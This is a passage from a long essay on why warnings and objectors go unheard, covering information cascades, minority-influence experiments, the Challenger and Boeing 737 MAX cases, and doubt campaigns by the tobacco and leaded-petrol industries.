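2. The second user can work out the first user's evidence from her answer. If his own agrees with it, he gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two users gave different answers, the third is no better informed than the first was, and follows his own evidence. If they gave the same answer, he should repeat it whatever his own evidence suggests.
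4. The fourth user knows that the third would have repeated that answer in any case, so she learns nothing from him. She is in the same position as he was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after her.

Surprisingly, if the first two users said "no change", that is also the better answer for a third user who has evidence of a change. If the program has not changed, the first user had a 70% chance of saying so. The second had an 85% chance of agreeing, because there was a 70% chance that his evidence also showed no change, and he would have agreed half the time in the remaining 30% of cases. The third had a 30% chance of receiving misleading evidence. The product is 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3, or about 0.179. If the program has changed, the same reasoning gives 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.137. The probability that the program has not changed is therefore about 57%.

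If the program really has changed, the first two users can lead everyone else to the right answer, "changed", or to the wrong one. The table shows how often each happens.

| Evidence of the first two users | Chance | Both answer "changed" | Answers differ | Both answer "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| First right, second wrong | 21% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0 |
| First wrong, second right | 21% | 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
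| Both wrong | 9% | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Total | 100% | 59.5% | 21% | 19.5% |

After two users, there is a 19.5% chance that everyone else will be wrong and a 21% chance that the two answers differ, in which case the process starts again with the next pair. The total chance of a wrong cascade is 19.5% + (21% × 19.5%) + (21% × 21% × 19.5%) and so on, which adds up to 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or 24.7%. About a quarter of the time, a thousand users would agree that nothing had changed, although roughly 700 of them had evidence that it had.

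If users whose evidence cancels out follow their own evidence instead of flipping a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 15.5%. But if just 21 users showed one another their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. A listener can therefore learn much more by asking people what they have noticed than by asking only whether they think there is a problem.

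Objectors also fare worse in the model if people start out sceptical. If users think a hidden change is less than 30% likely before they look at their evidence, then evidence that is right 70% of the time can't raise even the first user's estimate above one half. She therefore says "no change" whatever she has noticed. Everyone after her does the same, so no one ever reveals her evidence. This happens even though the users have no prejudice against anyone and each judges as well as she can from what she knows.

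Cascades can also produce false alarms. If the program has not changed but the first two users say it has, hundreds more may agree with them. A long thread of matching complaints is then little better as evidence than the first two, unlike the 400 independent fault reports in the earlier example.

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with agreement that people enforce by punishing dissenters, which tends to grow stronger the longer it lasts. The Horizon affair doesn't fit a simple cascade very well, because most of the convictions stood for another four years after the 2019 judgment. Many people had probably never heard of the judgment, and some of those who had were defending their own past decisions.

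### Blue slides and green answers

Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in France, thought that research on conformity had overlooked how minorities win. In an experiment by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), groups of six people, two of them confederates, named the colours of 36 slides in shades of blue. When the confederates called every slide green, 8.42% of the other members' answers were "green". When the confederates called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the figure was only 1.25%.

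Consistency thus made the minority nearly seven times as influential, but more than 90% of the answers still did not change. Asch's unanimous majorities produced wrong answers more than a third of the time, which is a large gap even though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. The consistent minority was also wrong, since the slides were blue. Its success is no reason to think that persistent objectors are more often right, and it is reasonable to refuse to be worn down by mistaken ones.

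Moscovici later argued that a minority can change what people privately perceive. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) had subjects look at a blue slide that a confederate called green, then name the colour of the afterimage they saw on a white screen. They reported that the afterimage shifted when subjects were led to believe that the confederate's view was a minority one. A later experiment, *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, used a less ambiguous slide and found shifts with both a majority and a minority. Its results fit a more ordinary explanation, that subjects were paying closer attention to the slides.

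Moscovici's findings suggest that an objector should never waver, but the man Schachter's clubs wanted to lose was the one who kept to his position. Both findings can be true, because Moscovici measured what people said about a slide and Schachter measured whom they wanted to keep. A group may come to accept someone's claim while wishing he would leave. In a long dispute, however, unpopularity can end the argument early. Lee Castleton was consistent in Moscovici's sense when he called the helpline 91 times, but someone who took him for a nuisance could have cited the same calls as evidence.

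Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists consistency, flexibility and an appearance of objectivity among the things that help a minority. An objector can be both consistent and flexible if she stands firm on the effect she has measured but is open to correction about its cause and the motive behind it, as the West Virginia engineers were about Volkswagen's emissions. Nobody seems to have tested this combination in the laboratory, so this is only a plausible reading of the two experiments.

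### Disputes with money, careers and the law at stake

Asch's subjects lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, and the evidence is mixed on whether people conform less when accuracy matters. The franc that Franzen and Mader paid cut errors by about a quarter, but they don't know what a larger sum would do. They also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues with 90 participants, some of whom could win $20 for accuracy. The prize roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. In an online quiz with 391 participants, people also relied more on the most popular answer when they were paid for correct ones.

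These results make sense if people who are unsure rely on others for information, since they have more reason to do so when a mistake would be serious. It is usually hard to tell whether a program has secretly changed, so high stakes may make onlookers follow the crowd more closely. However, the experiment with the $20 prize was small and needs repeating.

The groups in most of these experiments were also made up of strangers who would never meet again. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* summarises a Bosnian replication of Asch that found more conformity when the majority belonged to the subject's own group. Colleagues and neighbours may exert more pressure than a room of confederates. An employer can also threaten someone's job, which is one reason people inside firms, including AI companies, stay silent. The Post Office's managers also had a stake in Horizon, while Asch's confederates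 had none in the length of a line.

Other features of real disputes favour the objector. A laboratory subject has a few seconds to answer and no way to check, while a regulator or journalist can take months and order a test. Asch's student also had to stay with the group the experimenter had chosen, whereas Alan Bates could look for allies elsewhere.

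## The view that organisations cannot hear bad news

A large organisation may ignore a sound warning even if nobody sets out to suppress it, and even though it usually has people whose job is to look into doubts. People get used to some warning signs and keep other worries to themselves, and a manager who does hear bad news may carry on as before.

### How warnings fade

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), asked why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rings that the design did not allow for. Each time, they studied the damage, decided that the joint still had a margin of safety,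 and approved the next flight. They then judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted.

Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold would stiffen the rings. The string of successful flights counted against their warning, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed NASA's procedures, so she did not think rule-breaking explained the disaster.

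The management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that staff often say nothing about a problem because they think speaking up is useless or risky. Employees of OpenAI have also had to weigh whether to speak up. Managers encourage silence when they dislike criticism or assume that people who complain are only looking after themselves. They then hear few complaints and conclude that little is wrong. Keil, Smith and colleagues say in *Why didn't somebody tell me?* that senior managers can take months or even years to learn that a large project has gone wrong.

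Researchers who study software projects call it the "deaf effect" when a manager receives a warning and continues anyway. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, tested this in a laboratory by giving participants bad news about a software project. Participants tended to ignore the news if the person who brought it lacked credibility or had no assigned duty to report problems. They found such news less relevant and the project less risky, so they continued the project. Men saw less risk than women and were more likely to ignore the warning. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, adds that the effect is stronger when managers have an illusion of control or think their workplace is highly political.

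Part of this is again the effect of standing, since participants judged the message by who delivered it. They also had no real project at stake. But the finding about duties is new, and it suggests that an engineer who notices a flaw outside her own area is at a disadvantage even if everyone respects her.

### What MCAS did

Between October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is one of the fullest accounts of how Boeing developed the plane. It draws on interviews, information from whistleblowers and some 600,000 pages of records.

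In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 is a 1967 design that sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward. This changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Engine thrust tended to push the nose up further, and in one required test manoeuvre the control column slackened when it should have resisted smoothly. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

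MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. Sensors on either side of the nose measure the angle. When MCAS received a high reading, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

In the first version, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It required both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, which occurs in a hard turn. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed too. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Slow flight doesn't produce high G-forces, so the new version relied on angle of attack alone.

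MCAS used only one of the two angle sensors on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again after the pilots corrected it, unless they cut electrical power to the stabiliser. Boeing had earlier installed a safer MCAS on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once each time it was triggered, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after making the MAX version stronger.

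### The cost of training pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training pilots need when they move to a new version of a plane. At level A they may only have to read a bulletin, while level E requires training in a full simulator or the plane itself. One of Boeing's design objectives for the 737 MAX was that pilots of the previous 737 would need no more than level B training, which they could complete on a computer. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

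In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. The company's tracking system contained a complaint that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money in changed manuals and training. According to an email summarising the meeting, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised MCAS as a new function. They agreed to call the function MCAS inside Boeing but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system.

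They also obtained the agreement of an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who checks the company's work on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, senior managers approved the stronger MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote this. The FAA official who agreed to the request did not know about it, and the FAA officials responsible learned of it only after the first crash. That August the FAA provisionally approved level B training and estimated that the course would take about two hours.

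### Questions from Boeing's engineers

Inside Boeing, people had already noticed the weaknesses that would matter in the crashes.

| Date | What someone noticed or asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but did not tell the FAA |
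| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether the failure of a single angle sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| 15 June 2016 | An engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately |
| 16 June 2016 | Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, although the pilot could end up with the plane badly out of trim |

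The engineer who asked about the sensor in 2015 was an authorised representative, whose job included representing the FAA's interests. The engineer raised concerns again after a test flight in June 2016. Going by the results of Lee and colleagues, this engineer should have had a better chance than most of being heard. The others did reply, but they treated the matter mainly as one of meeting technical requirements. Despite the assurance that MCAS would shut down, it did not do so in either crash.

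Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation. They had decided no redesign was necessary, because crews could manage the problem with well-understood techniques. This was a reasoned judgement, and one crew did manage the problem the night before the first crash. But the FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds, and Boeing's own test pilot had taken more than ten.

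At least four authorised representatives knew about that simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule required them to. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives, 39% of those who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At the FAA, 49% of employees who answered a later survey believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason people don't report them. These match the two reasons Morrison and Milliken give for silence, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Formal dissent procedures are meant to overcome such silence, but FAA managers certified the MAX's rudder cable against the recommendations of at least 18 of the agency's officials.

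### Curtis Ewbank and Ed Pierson

The two best-known Boeing objectors were warning about things other than MCAS. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, wanted Boeing to add synthetic airspeed, a backup that calculates a plane's speed from several sources of data. The larger 787 already had it. BusinessDay reports that Ewbank said the system could detect faults in the angle sensors, so his proposal was relevant to the crashes.

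In his later complaint, Ewbank said managers had twice rejected the proposal because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", according to HeraldNet. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, then rejected it a third time for the same reasons. The committee dates an engineer's request for the system to 2013, while HeraldNet's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* dates Ewbank's own efforts to 2014. Ewbank resigned in 2015 when Boeing dismissed his concerns, and returned in 2018, according to AirInsight's *MAX Whistleblower Identifies Additional Issues with MAX* (2020).

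In a formal ethics complaint filed in 2019, after the second crash, Ewbank wrote that management was "more concerned with cost and schedule than safety or quality", according to CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019). Boeing passed the complaint to the Justice Department, and the FBI later interviewed him. Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max* notes that Ewbank was not sure synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. In June 2020 he wrote to the Senate that other known flaws would eventually overwhelm another crew, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Says MAX Process Flawed*. The FAA replied that it would consider all recommendations, Air Freight News reports.

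Ed Pierson was a senior supervisor at the Boeing factory in Renton, Washington, that built the 737 MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that pressure to keep to schedule was harming quality and safety. "All my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, and said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane.

Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson, a retired naval officer, testified that he told Campbell the armed forces would halt production over problems like these, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. The first crash came about three months later, and Pierson then wrote to Boeing's chief executive and board.

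Pierson's warning does not explain the first crash. A Florida workshop had rebuilt the faulty sensor, which came from another aircraft, and a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted it the day before the crash. Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor failure in the second crash on electrical faults dating from the plane's manufacture, while the American National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. But Pierson's concern about the factory gained support in January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, though nobody died. Workers at Renton had left out the bolts that should have held the panel.

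### After the first crash

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. The replacement sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged several of the warnings but did not mention using the cut-off switches. The next day's crew took off without this information. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

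On 6 November Boeing issued a bulletin on how to respond when a faulty sensor made the nose drop, but the bulletin did not mention MCAS. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day that also left out MCAS, after deleting a reference to it from the draft. Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS on 10 November, after they had asked, so most pilots learned of the system after it had helped to cause a crash.

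In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. At the end of January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid, and recommended that pilots receive only level A training on it. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

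Some people blamed the crews, as others had blamed sub-postmasters for the shortfalls that Horizon created. The Lion Air captain had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,100 hours. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that nothing supported the claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes.

### Drift or concealment?

Vaughan's idea fits the MAX less well than Challenger, because MCAS had no record of faults in airline service before October 2018 for anyone to get used to. The angle sensors did have such a record. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Such faults may have been tolerable when a false reading mainly set off alarms, but they became much more dangerous once software could move the stabiliser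 in response.

The decisions about MCAS fit better with the view that organisations fail to put together what their own people know. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found its failure catastrophic. He had relied on engineers who did not report to him. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. An international panel of regulators found a similar problem at the FAA, where separate groups had each received fragments of information about MCAS.

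Boeing's decisions about what to tell outsiders are harder to explain this way. The employees who chose to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim wrote that they wanted to avoid extra scrutiny and training. Boeing also concealed a fault in a different feature, an alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. It knew about the fault by August 2017, when it told its supplier that the alert did not work on most MAX planes. It planned to fix the software in 2020 and drafted a notice to airlines, but never sent the notice. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault, and the manual it gave Lion Air described the alert as though it worked.

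Boeing denies that it hid MCAS from the FAA or from airlines. Its lawyers pointed out that employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name and called it new, and the company told the committee that FAA staff had observed the stronger version in test flights. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, said Boeing left system details out of training material to avoid giving pilots more information than they needed. MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim, and a draft FAA review after the first crash found no breach of the rules. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, but said the company had played the system down. The committee found it "difficult to know" whether Boeing had meant to deceive pilots or had shown poor judgement.

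Prosecutors placed the blame more narrowly. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. According to the agreement, the two pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed and did not tell the officials who were deciding on training. The prosecutors also stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. The only person they charged was Forkner, who had asked the FAA in January 2017 to remove MCAS from another training document. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. That September, without admitting wrongdoing, Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1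 million to settle civil charges that they had misled investors about the plane's safety after the crashes.

After the Alaska Airlines accident, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms in December 2024. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion, including further money for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest. Lawyers for the families said they would appeal. The case against Boeing never went to trial, and no court has settled how far the concealment went beyond the two pilots.

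Boeing's defenders can fairly object that the engineers' questions stand out only because of the crashes. The committee's staff selected a few emails from a huge archive, and a programme of this size must produce many worries that come to nothing. But at least one of the engineers' worries would have been easy to address. In June 2016 Boeing employees met to review the repeated activation of MCAS. Their notes call the work needed an "easy fix", but they decided that the repeated activation broke no real requirement.

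## The view that objectors are discredited on purpose

According to the last of the six explanations, a company or government that stands to lose from an objection sometimes deliberately attacks the objector, or tries to keep anyone from finding out whether the objection is sound. Boeing, by contrast, did not attack the engineers whose questions it overrode.

### The tobacco companies' plan

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made the best-known case for this view in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), using documents that came out in lawsuits against the tobacco industry. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) summarises the story. In December 1952 Reader's Digest told a mass audience that cigarettes cause cancer, and the next year doctors showed that cigarette tar gave mice tumours. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public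 relations firm and agreed to use science to fight these findings. In 1954 their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that stressed favourable findings. The industry also funded its own research and published the results that helped it, although its scientists had already linked smoking to disease. The companies didn't need to prove that cigarettes were safe, because they could keep selling them as long as the question looked open.

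The social scientist Brian Martin has spent decades collecting cases of what happens to dissenters. Martin (2014), in *Dissent in science*, lists harassment, censorship, lost grants, transfers, dismissal and blacklisting. Martin (1998), in *Advice for dissident scholars*, points out that the official reason is usually poor performance. He suspects that the greatest damage is to colleagues, who see what happened and keep quiet. He also thinks such attacks work best where nearly all experts agree, since a single credible dissenter can turn a settled matter into a debate. The tobacco companies, by contrast, needed a debate because experts were starting to agree.

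Together, these accounts describe four methods: attack objectors personally, demand proof that nobody could yet have, pay for favourable research, and take away money or posts. The makers of leaded petrol used the first three, and there is some evidence that they or their allies used the fourth.

### A fuel called Ethyl

In the early 1920s car makers wanted more powerful engines, but the fuel in them tended to explode too early, a fault called knock. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped it. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a penny's worth treated a gallon, and Midgley expected to earn about $36 million a year. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, named the additive "Ethyl", and Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and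 Robert Kehoe*, notes that the word "lead" appeared nowhere on the label. When the fuel went on sale in February 1923, drivers knew that they were buying something new, but the name didn't tell them it contained lead.

Government chemists avoided the word "lead" too. General Motors was paying the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust, and one of the Bureau's chemists objected to using a trade name in official letters. His colleague replied that they were leaving out "lead" on purpose, in case the letters reached the newspapers. Rosner and Markowitz found this exchange in the archives, along with successive versions of the contract (*A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). In September 1923 the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for comment. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to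 sell the fuel, asked for and got the right to approve them as well. Everyone had also agreed to say nothing until the study was finished, but in July General Motors' director of research told the American Medical Association that it would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a chemistry professor named William Mansfield Clark wrote to warn the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The head of the Service's chemistry division opposed an investigation because it might take a year. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about the danger, Midgley answered that they had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

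### The Bayway deaths

In late October 1924, men at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 seriously ill among the 49 who worked there. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley blamed workers for ignoring instructions. At a press conference he washed his hands in the additive to show it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

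A dead man's father said the plant's doctors had told his son that the work wouldn't hurt him, and the county prosecutor believed that many of the men hadn't known the risk. The company's partners did know, and engineers from DuPont, which also made the additive, had visited in September and found the precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential DuPont report that Kovarik quotes. At DuPont's own plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, the New York Times uncovered more than 300 cases of lead poisoning in two years. A local editor told the paper that DuPont suppressed such news.

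The day after the last Bayway victim died, the Bureau of Mines announced that leaded exhaust seemed to pose little danger to the public. Its critics included Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and one of the country's leading authorities on lead. Kovarik says the critics noticed that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let the dust build up.

Emery Hayhurst, a respected specialist at Ohio's health department, also helped the defence. He advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group that opposed leaded petrol, while the Ethyl Corporation was paying him as a consultant. He secretly passed the group's criticisms to federal officials so they could prepare replies. He also wrote an editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* endorsing the fuel's "complete safety". The journal printed it unsigned, so readers would have taken it for the profession's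 view.

### Kehoe's rule

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Kettering and Howard told the meeting that nothing else would work, though General Motors had been studying ethyl alcohol for the same purpose since 1916. Hamilton said that inspectors might control a factory but hardly the whole country. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had refused to study the additive for General Motors because he wanted more independence, made the most accurate forecast. He said poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

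Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, gave the industry's answer. He promised that the company would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but said that nobody should discard something so useful on the basis of opinion. A New York hospital doctor proposed instead that the company withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown it to be safe. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains that Kehoe's rule suited the company either way, because it was right to sell the fuel if the lead was harmless, and could otherwise keep selling it for the many years needed to prove harm.

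Only long exposure could produce the proof Kehoe asked for, and his side soon controlled most of the research. The rule does have a respectable argument behind it, since a government that banned every suspect product would ban many harmless ones.

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales that May, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists. They studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel. They warned that years of wider use might still cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service left that research to the industry, as Kehoe advised. The industry built him a laboratory and paid all of his salary except a dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati.

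Not everyone on the industry's side was acting in bad faith. Hayhurst agreed in a private letter that ending public use of lead was a "wholesome" idea, but feared that human progress couldn't continue under such restrictions. He seems to have believed in the product, though he hid who paid him. Henderson had told newspapers that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in people nearby, but the harm researchers later established was slow and hard to see.

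### Patterson's clean laboratory

For forty years Kehoe taught that lead was a natural part of the human body and did no harm below a certain threshold. His evidence was that he found lead in people who didn't work with it, both employees at the Dayton plant who never handled the additive and villagers outside Mexico City. But the people he used for comparison were contaminated too, because the employees were still exposed to lead at the plant and the villagers cooked in pots and ate off plates that contained it.

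Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), discovered the mistake while trying to measure the age of the earth. He needed to detect tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but kept finding far too much. Lead was in his chemicals, the air and even his hair. He filtered the air, purified the water and chemicals, and put his staff in gowns and masks. Other laboratories had been unknowingly contaminating every sample with lead, so their figures for a clean environment were too high. Patterson later measured the lead in ancient mummies, tuna from deep water and ice from Greenland, where each layer preserved lead from the time it formed.

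Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. In his 1965 paper he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult" and estimated that people carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, as Caltech's *Getting Lead Out* recounts. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology, but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

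By Needleman's account, visitors from the Ethyl Corporation then tried, in Patterson's words, to "buy me out" with research money for results that favoured them. He answered with a lecture predicting that science would shut down their business. After that, the Public Health Service declined to renew his long-standing contract, and he lost another with the American Petroleum Institute. Patterson wrote to Needleman in 1992 that members of Caltech's board had tried to have him fired. He kept his job and found other funding. But when the National Research Council assembled a panel on airborne lead in 1970, it left out Patterson and three other experts who thought the danger serious, and made Kehoe a consultant.

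In 1972 the EPA proposed limits on lead in petrol to protect health. It had decided that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the official in charge still had trouble finding scientists who would support the proposal publicly. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986. Researchers now think no level of lead is safe, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

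### When an attack backfires

Martin argues that suppression can backfire on those responsible if others see it. His example is Ralph Nader, who criticised the safety of American cars in the 1960s. General Motors put him under surveillance, and the company's credibility suffered badly when this became public. In *Breaking the siege* (2012), Martin says that attackers therefore try to limit outrage by covering up their actions, disparaging the target, reinterpreting events, using official procedures that look fair, and intimidating those involved.

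Publicity hurt the makers of leaded petrol for a while. Workers had died at Dayton and Deepwater before October 1924 without much notice. After Bayway reached the front pages, New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel. But sales resumed after the committee's report, and New York's ban lasted only a little over three years. Martin's claim is also hard to test, because an attack that nobody notices can't backfire and historians rarely record it.

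### How genuine results can mislead

An interested party can also defeat an objector without attacking her or faking anything. Weatherall and colleagues showed how with a computer model of the tobacco companies' methods. Scientists in the model compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. They share their results and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policy-makers do no experiments themselves. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the scientists' genuine results that make the new treatment look worse.

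An invented example shows the effect. An official thinks a new treatment is equally likely to work 55% or 45% of the time, and it actually works 55% of the time. Ten teams each try it on ten patients and have 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 successes. Each success multiplies the odds that the treatment works 55% of the time by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 11/9, and each failure divides them by 11/9. The odds therefore end up at 11/9 raised to the power of successes minus failures.

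| Results the official sees | Successes | Failures | Chance she gives the new treatment of being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten teams | 55 | 45 | 88% |
| Five teams (8, 6, 6, 5 and 3) | 28 | 22 | 77% |
| The same five, plus the propagandist's three (4, 4 and 3) | 39 | 41 | 40% |
| The propagandist's three alone | 11 | 19 | 17% |

In the third row she counts one team twice, because she hears about it from two people. If she noticed the repetition, her estimate would be 60%, still well below the 77% she reached without the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues also found a weaker effect when they removed double counting. In many runs of their main model, the scientists all reached the truth while the policy-makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

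Small studies make this much easier. If a treatment works 55% of the time, a trial of ten patients has about a 26% chance of showing more failures than successes. The chance is about 13% with a hundred patients and less than 0.1% with a thousand. A propagandist who pays for research therefore does best to split it into the smallest studies people will accept. At the extreme, he could run a thousand studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so failures. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because if an official still listens to only five, the propagandist has more misleading results to choose from.

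The policy-makers in the model never ask why someone is showing them a particular result, though a wary official would. The model therefore shows that selective sharing can work, but not how much it contributed to the delay over tobacco. The fact that the public was misled also does not prove that anyone meant to mislead it. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result from each side for balance, and this alone slowed the policy-makers' acceptance of the truth.

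### Luddites and conspiracy theorists

Giving someone an unflattering name is an easier way to discredit them. The original Luddites were English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who were losing their livelihoods as factories mechanised. Labour organising was illegal, so they smashed machines, and the army crushed them. They had a specific grievance about who would be harmed by a change, but "Luddite" now means a person who dislikes technology in general. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) argues that such names keep sceptics out of policy debates, as "doomer" might now do to people who warn about AI. Its example is a panel on computers in schools, convened by President Clinton's advisory council, which invited none of the prominent doubters. However, the organisers may have chosen people who agreed with them without using a label to exclude anyone.

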